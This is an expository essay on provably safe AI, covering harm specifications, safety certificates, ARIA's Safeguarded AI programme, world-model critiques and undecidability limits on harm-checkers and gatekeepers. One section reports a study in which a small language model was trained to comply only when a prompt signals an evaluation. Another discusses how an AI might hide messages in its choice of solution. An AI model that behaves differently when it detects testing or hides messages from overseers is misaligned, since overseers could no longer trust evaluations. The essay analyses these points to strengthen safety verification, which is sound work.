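Any action in a hospital carries some risk, so a specification that forbids all risk would forbid everything. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. One way to write this is:

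P(harm if the robot acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ δ

Suppose δ is 0.01 percentage points a day and "harm" means that someone in the hospital becomes seriously ill or injured because of a delivery or the lack of one. If the robot does nothing, nurses deliver the medicines and are sometimes late. The hospital can't tell how often it will be busy, so its world model includes both quiet and busy days. All the numbers here are invented:

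| Kind of day | Robot does nothing | Robot delivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.50% | 0.30% | −0.20 points |
| Busy | 1.00% | 0.60% | −0.40 points |

The robot meets the specification on both kinds of day. If the model also included well-staffed days, when the risk is 0.20% without the robot and 0.25% with it, the robot would fail, because the difference of 0.05 percentage points is five times the limit.

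The verifier has to compare the two risks on the same kind of day. If it instead bounds each risk separately across both kinds of day in the table, it finds that the risk is at most 0.60% with the robot and at least 0.50% without it, so the robot might add up to 0.10 percentage points. The verifier then rejects the robot, even though the robot lowers the risk on both kinds of day.

A robot that never moves always meets this specification, because its difference is zero. The specification also doesn't depend on who suffers the harm, so a robot could injure some visitors as long as it prevented enough medicines from arriving late. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a definition of harm for single events, under which an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. A late delivery of medicine can count as harm if the default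 is delivery on time, but not if the default is no delivery at all.

### Certificates

Checking every state soon becomes impossible, because each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. With 300 such facts there can be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Positions and speeds that vary continuously can take infinitely many values. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence proves the desired property without anyone having to list the states.

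A *barrier function* is a certificate that a system stays out of forbidden states. It assigns a number to every state. The number must be zero or more at the start and negative in every forbidden state, and no permitted move may take it from zero or more to below zero. The system therefore never reaches a forbidden state.

For the robot approaching Ward 3, this function works:

B(d, v) = d − v(v − 1)/2

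The second term is the robot's stopping distance. From 5 metres a second, for example, the robot slows to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres. At the start, B(3, 0) is 3, and B is negative whenever the robot is beyond the door, because d is then negative. The software permits only moves that keep B at zero or more, so the third condition holds too.

It remains to show that the robot always has a permitted move. If it brakes, its speed becomes v − 1 and its distance becomes d − (v − 1). The new value of B is

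d − (v − 1) − (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 = d − v(v − 1)/2,

which is the same as before. A robot that is already standing still can simply stay where it is. This proof works for a corridor of any length and a robot with any top speed, whereas the model checker would have to start again for each.

Finding the right function takes more thought than checking it. An engineer might first try d − v. When the robot is 6 metres from the door and moving at 5 metres a second, d − v is 1. Braking as hard as possible takes it to 2 metres from the door at 4 metres a second, where d − v is −2. This counterexample is enough to reject the guess.

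A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles into a desired state. It is zero in that state, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system runs. During the robot's emergency stop, speed is a Lyapunov function because it falls by 1 every second until it reaches zero. For systems that involve chance, a related certificate, called a supermartingale, is only required not to rise on average. If it is never negative, starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 in every forbidden state, the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is at most 1%.

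Nobody can write such functions by hand for a system like a power grid controlled by a neural network. Engineers can instead train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Ammann wants tools that store these learned certificates, find counterexamples to the faulty ones and use those counterexamples to guide the next search. The checker still has to confirm that the conditions hold in every state, not just in a sample. This can be difficult for a large network, but it doesn't require trusting how the network was trained.

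### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. In their plan, computer chips run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the chip's safety requirements. Drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories also require proofs before they act. AI systems may write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. They expect that most of the programs will not be neural networks, because researchers will extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

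Tegmark and Omohundro's plan avoids a major weakness of Kornai's because it relies on hardware that would make violations impossible, whatever norms the AGI accepts. However, the proof covers only the kinds of hardware tampering that the designers have modelled, and Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

Their argument that there is no other path starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every model of some premises can be proved from them. Computers have finitely many states. So if a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find it.

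The theorem supports only a weaker conclusion. If a property has no proof, it fails in some situation that the premises allow, but this situation may be impossible in reality. Suppose the engineers leave out the premise that the door of Ward 3 is locked. They can't prove that the robot stays out, even though it can't get in. The argument works better if the premises describe every possible move of a finite system, as in the model-checking example. Even then, a proof may exist that nobody has found.

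Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument, about confidence. They accept that a system could be safe even if nobody has proved it, but point out that people would then have to rely on evidence that a clever adversary can manipulate. This is a good reason to want proofs where an adversary is likely, though it doesn't show that nothing else can work. Both later co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple and colleagues, which says that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to such guarantees. Another route would be to extract an understandable policy from a black-box system and prove that policy safe directly, without a separate world model.

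### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed the programme at first, and its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks what the AI does.

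In November 2025, ARIA stopped a competition to choose a team that would develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than he had expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants.

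Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser. In her thesis of May 2026, she reports that the £18 million for machine learning has gone to tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and verify formal models, programs and proofs. She adds that the programme changed partly because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient instead.

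ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its first priority. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's page from mid-2026, progress since then had refuted the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Cybersecurity is urgent because AI is getting better at cyberattacks, and work in this field gives quick feedback. It also has a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

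According to the newest version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites proposals for security software with machine-checked proofs and reviews them every quarter. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system they verify. The programme will run until the end of 2027.

This work is more achievable than building a gatekeeper for every powerful AI, and it doesn't need international agreement. It also provides a different kind of protection. A verified firewall can keep an AI system out of a water company's computers whatever the system's goals are, but it doesn't limit what the system does elsewhere.

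## Translating norms and the world into formulas

A proof about a machine is only as good as its definitions and its world model. Suppose the hospital wants to prove that its delivery robot obeys the norm "do not harm people", which is much broader than staying out of Ward 3. Engineers have to write the norm as a formula, define its terms using things the robot can measure, and describe how those measurements relate to the real building and the people in it. If they make a mistake in any of these steps, the robot can injure a patient even though the proof is valid.

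### What counts as harm

Under a simple definition of harm, an action harms people if they would have been better off had the agent done something else. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives an example where this definition fails. A military drone finds two neighbouring camps, one housing refugees and the other housing rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the wrong camp and kills the refugees. If it had held its fire, the rebels would have killed them anyway, so under the simple definition the drone did not harm them. A prover using this definition could correctly prove that the attack complied with a norm against harming refugees.

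Beckers and colleagues use a causal model instead, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 for the person affected, and there is a default utility, which is roughly what that person could fairly expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse for them than the default.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

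To test the second condition, we change the action but may hold other facts as they actually were. In the drone example, we hold fixed that the rebels killed nobody. The refugees then survive without the bomb, so the bomb harmed them. The harm is *strict* if it is also true that the alternative would not really have led to something even worse.

The definitions disagree about a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead of it on a motorway. It will crash in 8 seconds, and its manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to react to a warning. The car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, its driver. His utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if the car had carried on and 1, the default, if he had escaped unhurt. Bob says that he would have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the verdicts are these:

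| Definition | Options in the model: fence or carry on | Options in the model: fence, carry on or alert Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob would have been better off otherwise | No harm | Harm |
| Harm, as Beckers and colleagues define it | Harm | Harm |
| Strict harm | No | Yes |

If the model has only two options, a norm against all harm forbids both, because carrying on would harm Bob too. The manufacturer would therefore have to limit the norm to strict harm. It could then prove that steering into the fence complies, but only because its engineers left "alert Bob" out of the model. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, and they consider it an advantage that their definition shows exactly what the two sides disagree about. This would help in court, but the engineers have to choose a model before the car goes on sale.

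They also leave the default to the modeller. In their example, a customer who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects a tip. The companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the account to amounts of harm.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what an agent does with a default *action* instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that if following clinical guidelines is the default action, a doctor who follows them and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction has done no harm under this definition. Richens and colleagues object that the definition used by Beckers and colleagues lets the modeller get a verdict of harm by choosing which facts to hold fixed. Both objections seem right. If the robot's default action were "follow the delivery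 protocol", the hospital could prove that the robot never harms anyone, even if the protocol is dangerous.

### Plausible axioms that contradict each other

A system that allocates hospital beds or vaccines often can't avoid harming somebody, so it needs a way to compare outcomes. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, warns that reasonable-sounding principles for doing this can be inconsistent. His simplest example is a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about four conditions on ranking populations:

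- *Quality:* there is an equal population with very high welfare that is at least as good as any population, however large, with very low positive welfare.
- *Dominance addition:* making everyone better off and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.
- *Inequality aversion:* for any well-off group, there is a larger badly-off group such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to share one level of welfare, which need only be higher than that of the badly off.
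- *Egalitarian dominance:* if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.

To see the contradiction, suppose that welfare of 1, 2 or 3 counts as very low and 100 as very high:

1. Start with the excellent population that the quality condition promises, say 1,000 people at 100.
2. Raise them all to 101 and add an enormous crowd at 1. By dominance addition, this is no worse.
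3. Put everyone at 2. If the crowd is large enough, inequality aversion makes this no worse either.
4. Put everyone at 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.

So the huge population at 3 is better than the 1,000 people at 100. But the quality condition implies that the 1,000 people are at least as good, which is a contradiction. If engineers gave a prover all four conditions as axioms, it could therefore prove that any allocation of vaccines was the best one.

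Eckersley doubts that learning values from people would help if the system still ends up with a single complete ranking. He also thinks it would be irresponsible to build in a controversial answer while people disagree so much about which condition to give up. He prefers a ranking with gaps, in which some outcomes are not ranked as better than, worse than or equal to others. At least two of the four comparisons have to stay open, because if only the one between the 1,000 people and the population at 3 were open, the other three would still settle it. When a system reaches a gap, it might ask a person, do nothing or choose at random, but Eckersley finds none of these ideal.

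The theorem doesn't hinder a delivery robot, which never has to rank populations. Kornai's modest aim also remains possible, since a rule against catastrophe doesn't require ranking everything else. The theorem matters more for systems that plan public health or economic policy, which affect how many people will live and how well. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom and knowledge, and cites impossibility results about fairness.

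### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Language models can now do much of the work of writing formulas. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1 on 103 short arguments, 47 of which used reasoning typical of bioethics. In one, a patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. The conclusion is that you ought to treat the patient, because a confused refusal is not an autonomous decision.

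The model translated the premises, the conclusion and an explanation connecting them into formulas. Isabelle then checked that the premises were consistent and tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and could revise the explanation, up to three times. The researchers compared first-order logic, standard deontic logic (KD), system E and Carmo and Jones's logic. The best combination, GPT-4o with standard deontic logic, succeeded on 80 of the 103 arguments (77.67%). First-order logic led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer proofs. Standard deontic logic fails when somebody violates a norm. System E and Carmo and Jones's logic are designed for that case, but the models did worse with them because they made more syntax errors.

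Newer models would probably score higher. The more important limitation is that success meant only that Isabelle found a proof from consistent premises. The formulas might still mean something different from the sentences, and a model that keeps revising its explanation until the proof works may just add whatever premise the proof requires.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) show in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that even carefully written specifications can often be wrong. They audited CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification that people had written in Lean. Three AI systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, wrote their own specifications, programs and proofs. The audit found that the reference specifications for 80 of the 161 problems were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every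 finding. Lean had still accepted proofs that programs met these specifications, for 34 problems with Claude, 33 with GPT-5.4 and 24 with Kimi.

Most of the faults were slips in writing Lean, which accounted for 48 of the 80. In 15 problems, the specification had "P and Q" where it needed "if P, then Q". In another 12, Lean grouped the parts of a formula differently from what its author intended. A mistake of this kind could be disastrous for the robot. Suppose its engineers want to say that if a person is near (N), the robot moves slowly (S), and if it reverses (R), it beeps (B). They write

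N → S ∧ R → B

without brackets. Lean applies ∧ before →, so the formula means that if a person is near, then the robot beeps if it is both moving slowly and reversing. A robot that races past people satisfies this, because it isn't moving slowly. The engineers could prove that it meets the specification and let it loose in the corridors.

The AI systems made fewer mistakes than the people had. Over several attempts, Claude wrote an arguably valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems, though this count rests mostly on the AI's own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected. For 13 other problems, the reference specification was sound but the English allowed another defensible reading, and no proof can determine which reading the customer wanted.

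Comparing two specifications exposed most of the faults, while trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half. So it is probably worth having two teams or AI systems write a specification independently, then trying to prove the two versions equivalent. This doesn't help if both contain the same mistake, and CLEVER's test also counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. All of CLEVER's problems are single functions, and "do not harm people" is much harder to specify formally than any of them.

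### Who counts as a person

Suppose the engineers avoid defining harm and require only that the robot keep at least half a metre away from every person. The robot can't sense people directly, so the engineers define a person as anything that its camera's neural network scores above 0.9. A patient who has collapsed under a blanket in the corridor scores 0.6, and the robot drives into the patient. The proof that the robot keeps its distance from every "person" is still valid, because the patient doesn't meet the definition.

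Kornai has a similar worry about agents, whom the PGC protects. The machine-checked version of Gewirth's argument assumes that agents agree about who is an agent, but people themselves seem to decide this largely by similarity. Few people mind poisoning termites, while cruelty to higher animals is a crime. People have also denied their opponents' rights by declaring them subhuman, and Kornai asks what would stop an AGI from doing the same to humanity. He suggests three remedies:

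- *Behave better.* Kornai doubts that a higher intelligence would look favourably on a species that lets its own members starve in preventable famines.
- *Build recognition in.* Engineers could give AGIs a way of detecting agents that is deeply integrated into the system and that the AGI values too much to remove. His model is mirror neurons, which help animals recognise others as agents and make up about 13% of one motor area in a monkey's brain.
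- *Prove that every agent needs it.* A theorem might show that a rational agent ought to equip itself to recognise other agents, or at least to treat whatever looks and acts like one as one, to be on the safe side. Kornai does not know how to prove this.

Better behaviour might improve an AGI's opinion of us, but it doesn't solve the problem of recognition, because under the PGC agents have rights however badly they behave. Building recognition into an AGI could work, but the AGI would then have to value recognition as well as follow a proof, and Kornai had hoped to bind AGIs whatever they value. The theorem would fit his plan best. Beyleveld's precautionary argument is a step towards it, but somebody still has to turn "acts like an agent" into a measurable test. A lenient test would also protect other AI systems, perhaps including some that people urgently need to switch off.

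Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that no finite set of behavioural tests can establish that an AGI recognises and respects people if it can detect signs that it is being tested. A test can't distinguish two hypotheses about which norms a system follows if every possible result is equally likely under both. Suppose one robot always treats patients as people, and another does so only when it detects signs of a test. If every test contains such signs, both robots pass with the same results.

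As an example, Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt clearly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. The theorem is not very surprising, since it assumes that systems can detect tests and are flexible enough to act on this. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests still reveal failures and measure how a system behaves within the range they cover, but thinks that identifying the system's norms requires information from inside it. A proof about the robot's program avoids the problem because it covers every input, not just those used in tests. But the proof still needs a formula for "person", and if that formula is wrong, the proof guarantees the wrong thing.

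### Dickson's objection to world models

A robot that recognises every person can still hit one if its safety proof relies on a false assumption about the world. For example, the proof might assume that the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second. On a freshly mopped floor, the robot may slow less quickly than that and could slide into a visitor.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that such gaps will prevent strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near future. He criticizes Tegmark and Omohundro's plan and the guaranteed safe AI scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues. He points out that engineers used formal verification for the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that bugs would not make its software fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. In one analysis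 he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

Biology is even harder to model. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope for proofs that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require a detailed description of its starting state. A team at Google took years to map one millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concludes that we may at best get guarantees about rough approximations of reality over short periods.

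He also accuses supporters of promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that this is unfair because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This reply is correct for the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues, but even a proof that the risk is below 1% requires a world model that doesn't understate that risk.

### Bounds instead of exact predictions

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the most detailed reply. She argues that a world model has to be accurate but need not be exact. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, which allows for everything that could happen and perhaps much that couldn't. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. For the robot, the engineers could assume only that the brakes always work at least a quarter as well as they should. At 2 metres a second, the robot would then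 have to allow 8 metres to stop instead of 2. This would make the robot slower, but the proof would also cover the wet floor.

Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. Scientists would model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus into a cell, rather than simulate a body. If no pairing could, the virus cannot infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that errs on the side of safety.

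She admits that the full plan is too hard for current capabilities. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks that proofs about DNA would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A more basic problem is that the test replaces "harmful" with "able to infect people". Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert harmful DNA directly into human cells, so the DNA wouldn't need to be able to enter them by itself. A virus that destroys wheat could cause a famine without infecting anyone. A machine could make both this DNA and this virus despite a valid proof that it makes nothing able to infect people.

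One of Dickson's readers objects that the original proposal was narrower and included machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. Checking DNA against a list of known pathogens is far easier, but the list leaves out new ones, which are among the most worrying things an AI could help someone design.

In the comments on LessWrong, Omohundro replies to Dickson that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary life, and that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter doubts that the laws help much, because nobody can derive how water freezes from them without observing real water to choose the right approximations. Omohundro's point about design is stronger, since engineers can give a robot brakes with a known minimum force. But it doesn't extend to the human body, which engineers can't redesign to make it easier to model.

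### Narrow domains and run-time monitors

Another objection in the same discussion applies even when everything involved is software. If a programmer proves that a program does exactly what it should, its ordinary requests might still trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. To rule out such harm, the proof would need a description of every system the program might affect.

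Ammann recommends guaranteed safe AI mainly for domains that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't think it suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what individual people do. She and Dickson disagree less on this point than the tone of the debate suggests, since he also expects verification to improve cars, drones and the software that runs power plants. But she also wants to contain AI systems that can manipulate people, and one reader asks how anyone could write a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

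Ammann's post contains a partial answer, which is to require the system to prove both that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists. The system could then only give that solution or decline, so it could convey at most one bit and would have almost no room to hide a message. But most useful tasks, such as planning a hospital's deliveries, have many acceptable solutions. For such tasks, Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice between solutions can carry, which would give up some rigour.

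She also recommends a run-time monitor that hands control to a cautious backup controller when the world model proves wrong. It then only has to be proved that the backup can still recover over the next few steps, not that the main controller will always be safe. Because the guarantee depends on the world model, it makes sense to keep checking the model, though one critic objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

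Monitoring is useful only if it reveals an error in time to correct it. A robot that detects its wheels slipping can slow down long before it reaches a visitor. But if a synthesis machine has produced a virus that its model wrongly classified as harmless, the first sign of the error may be people falling ill, which a backup controller cannot undo.

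## What undecidability and incompleteness rule out

Even with a perfect definition of harm and a perfect model of its building, the hospital could not have a program that examines any software for the robot and always determines correctly whether the robot will ever do harm. Several papers wrongly infer from this that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. The theorems behind this result do limit what a checker can do, and a related theorem limits how far an AI system can trust its own proofs.

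### From the halting problem to a harm-checker

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts or runs for ever. Suppose such a checker existed. We could then write a program, Contrary, that takes the code of any program and uses the checker to test whether that program halts when given its own code as input. If the checker's answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if the answer is no, it halts. Given its own code, Contrary does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about Contrary.

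A universal harm-checker is impossible for the same reason. Take any program M and write this software for the robot:

1. Simulate M while standing still.
2. If M halts, drive into Ward 3.

The robot enters the ward if and only if M halts. So if a checker could determine for any software whether the robot ever enters the ward, it could also determine for any program whether that program halts, which is impossible.

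Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this result to semantic properties, which depend on what a program computes and not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program has it.

Strictly, the theorem covers only the outputs a program computes from its inputs, while entering a ward happens during a run. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) therefore proves the result directly from the halting problem, with two assumptions. At least one program must break the rule, and simulating M beforehand must neither break the rule nor prevent that program from breaking it later. A rule with a deadline fails the second assumption. If the robot has to stay out of Ward 3 only until noon, the simulation may run past noon, when driving in no longer breaks the rule. A checker could in principle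 decide whether a program obeys such a rule by checking every possible run up to noon.

### Whether superintelligence can be contained

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the argument to AI far more intelligent than any human. They define a function Harm(R, D), which determines whether program R harms humans when the world is in state D, and a function Control(R, D), which runs R if and only if it does no harm. Since a program can run any computation and then harm people, Harm cannot exist for all programs, and neither can Control. They apply this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate every program, that its input can include anything such a program could receive, and that its language has an instruction that harms humans.

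The theorem is correct, but it does not support the paper's title. In the theorem, control means running every harmless program as well as stopping every harmful one. A system that only has to stop harmful programs can refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a proof of harmlessness. It will never run a harmful program, though it will refuse some harmless ones.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares verifying a program to proving a theorem. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Likewise, engineers need to know about the particular program they want to use, and they can write it to be easy to verify.

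Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They argue that a superintelligence can run arbitrary programs, so proving it safe would require proving arbitrary programs safe. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2021, because AI agents routinely write and run their own code. But a system can run arbitrary code and still be provably harmless. For example, the robot could simulate any program on a computer with no connection to its motors. Engineers could prove that it stays out of the ward without knowing anything about those programs. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* overlooks this possibility when it infers from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

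Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and so can't help with a machine that takes in the state of the world and tackles epidemics or poverty. Such a machine would be extremely hard to verify, but not because of undecidability. The operating-system kernel seL4 is written in C, a general-purpose language, and its developers proved it correct.

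Their illustration of how hard these questions are, the busy beaver, has since lost some of its force. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before halting. In 2021 nobody knew whether the best known five-state program, which runs for 47,176,870 steps, was a busy beaver, because about 40 others might have run longer. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was and checked the proof in Coq, a proof assistant, but there is still no method that finds the busy beaver for every program size.

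The conclusion that even the best harm-checker must have some positive error rate holds only if the checker has to answer yes or no. The Linux operating system, for example, has a verifier that accepts an extension to its kernel only if it can prove the extension safe. If the verifier rejects a safe extension, the programmer can rewrite the extension.

### Building systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, advise engineers to start with parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it, rather than build an arbitrary system and verify it afterwards. A finite set of parts is enough to build infinitely many systems with that property.

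The property they discuss most is halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts, as does any finite chain of such networks. An agent that calls a network in a loop may never halt, so they propose adding a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a reward that falls over time, which gives the agent a reason to stop but doesn't guarantee that it will.

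If a system always halts and its input is always L bits long, a program can test its output for all 2ᴸ inputs, so whether the system is safe becomes decidable. Melo and colleagues admit that this is usually impractical. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable number, but 80 bits can hold only ten letters of text, and a million computers that each tested a billion inputs a second would take 38 years to test every input of that length.

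Guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable only if the length of the input is also limited, so the claim that halting alone is enough goes too far. Suppose the robot's software takes a number n, simulates a program M for n steps, and sends the robot into Ward 3 if M has halted by then. This software always halts. But it keeps the robot out of Ward 3 for every n exactly when M never halts, and no checker can determine that for every M.

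Melo and colleagues' other proposal is more practical and works much like the Airlock. A "judge" program examines each output before it takes effect and replaces any unacceptable output with a default that the judge accepts. Like the Airlock's control routine, the default has to be safe in every situation. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

### "For all" and "there exists"

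Kang and Kim explain why tests can show that software is unsafe but not that it is safe. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has broken the rule. A computer can settle any single case by running P for s steps. The claim that P is safe covers all cases:

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

Logicians call this a Π₁ statement. One violation refutes it, but no number of passed tests proves it. The claim that a sentence has a proof is a Σ₁ statement, of the form "there exists a p such that p is a proof of the sentence". Finding a proof establishes the claim, but failing to find one doesn't refute it, however many attempts are made.

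They use this to work out what a better AI could change. In their model, an AI proposes candidates, such as ways into the ward, and a program checks each one until a stopping rule ends the search. They assume that the AI and the stopping rule are computable and that no program can decide whether an arbitrary problem has a solution. Any solution the search reports is correct, but for infinitely many problems it stops without finding a solution that exists. If there were only finitely many such problems, programmers could add a list of them and obtain a program that decides whether any problem has a solution, which contradicts the assumption.

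This adds little to Rice's theorem mathematically, but it is relevant to the natural hope that a better AI could overcome the limit. A better AI finds more break-ins and more proofs in the same time. But however good it is, its failure to find a way into the ward doesn't prove that none exists.

A particular program can still be proved safe, because a finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. The barrier function for the robot does this by showing that no single step leads from a safe state to a forbidden one. Kang and Kim include four assumptions in the trusted base of such a proof: the checker accepts only genuine proofs, the proof's theory is consistent, the definitions mean what people intend, and the model includes everything the real system can do. They also report that AI testing has found three more soundness faults in Lean, which version 4.34.0 fixed.

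Consistency matters because a consistent theory cannot prove a false safety claim about the model. Suppose a theory T proved that the robot never enters the ward, but the model contained a run in which it did. Anyone could check that run in finitely many steps, and T can prove the result of any such check. T would then prove both that the robot never enters the ward and that it does, so T would be inconsistent.

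Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove it, but that theory's consistency is then in question. A proof about a robot therefore replaces an assumption about that robot with an assumption about the theory used in the proof. This is a large improvement, because all proofs of this kind share that theory and mathematicians have studied it for decades, but it doesn't remove all doubt.

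### The safe programs a checker must miss

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what a gatekeeper can establish if it sees a program's code and must have evidence for every verdict. His theorems assume that the programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory, and that a program which always halts can check each piece of evidence. He considers three rules:

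| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

The halting problem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. Confidentiality is harder because it requires comparing two runs that differ only in the secret. If one run has published less than the other, it may have stopped, which would reveal the secret, or it may just be slow. No finite record can show that a system will answer every request, because more requests may come, or that it will leave one unanswered for ever, because a customer who is still waiting may yet get an answer.

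Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that a given gatekeeper cannot certify:

*Search for evidence, acceptable to this gatekeeper, that this program never opens the ward door. If you find it, open the door.*

If the gatekeeper's rules certified the program, the program would find the evidence and open the door, and the certificate would be false. So if the rules never certify an unsafe program, they don't certify this one. Its search then never succeeds and it never opens the door, which means the program is safe but uncertified. This is a program-safety version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent theory of the relevant kind leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. Pérez-Acle estimates that if the gatekeeper's verifier is n bits long, the safe program it fails to certify is only a constant number of bits longer. A longer verifier can certify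 more programs, but it will always fail to certify some safe program of about its own length.

When the harm is a forbidden action, the gatekeeper can reject some safe programs without giving up any safe behaviour. The missed program never does anything visible, so the hospital could replace it with an empty program, which is easy to certify. More generally, engineers can take any program and replace the instruction that opens the door with one that stops the program. The new version is obviously safe, and if the original was safe too, the two behave identically. This works only if engineers can identify and remove the instruction that causes the harm, so it doesn't work for "injure a patient", which corresponds to no single instruction.

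A gatekeeper that certifies only programs that answer every request must exclude some behavior that meets this requirement. Suppose it certifies a list of programs that always answer with a number. Another program could receive a number n, run the nth program on the list with input n, and add 1 to the result. This program also always answers, but it behaves differently from every program on the list. In practice, a deadline usually removes the problem by turning the duty to answer into a rule against a forbidden event. For example, "the medicine arrives eventually" becomes "noon never passes without the medicine".

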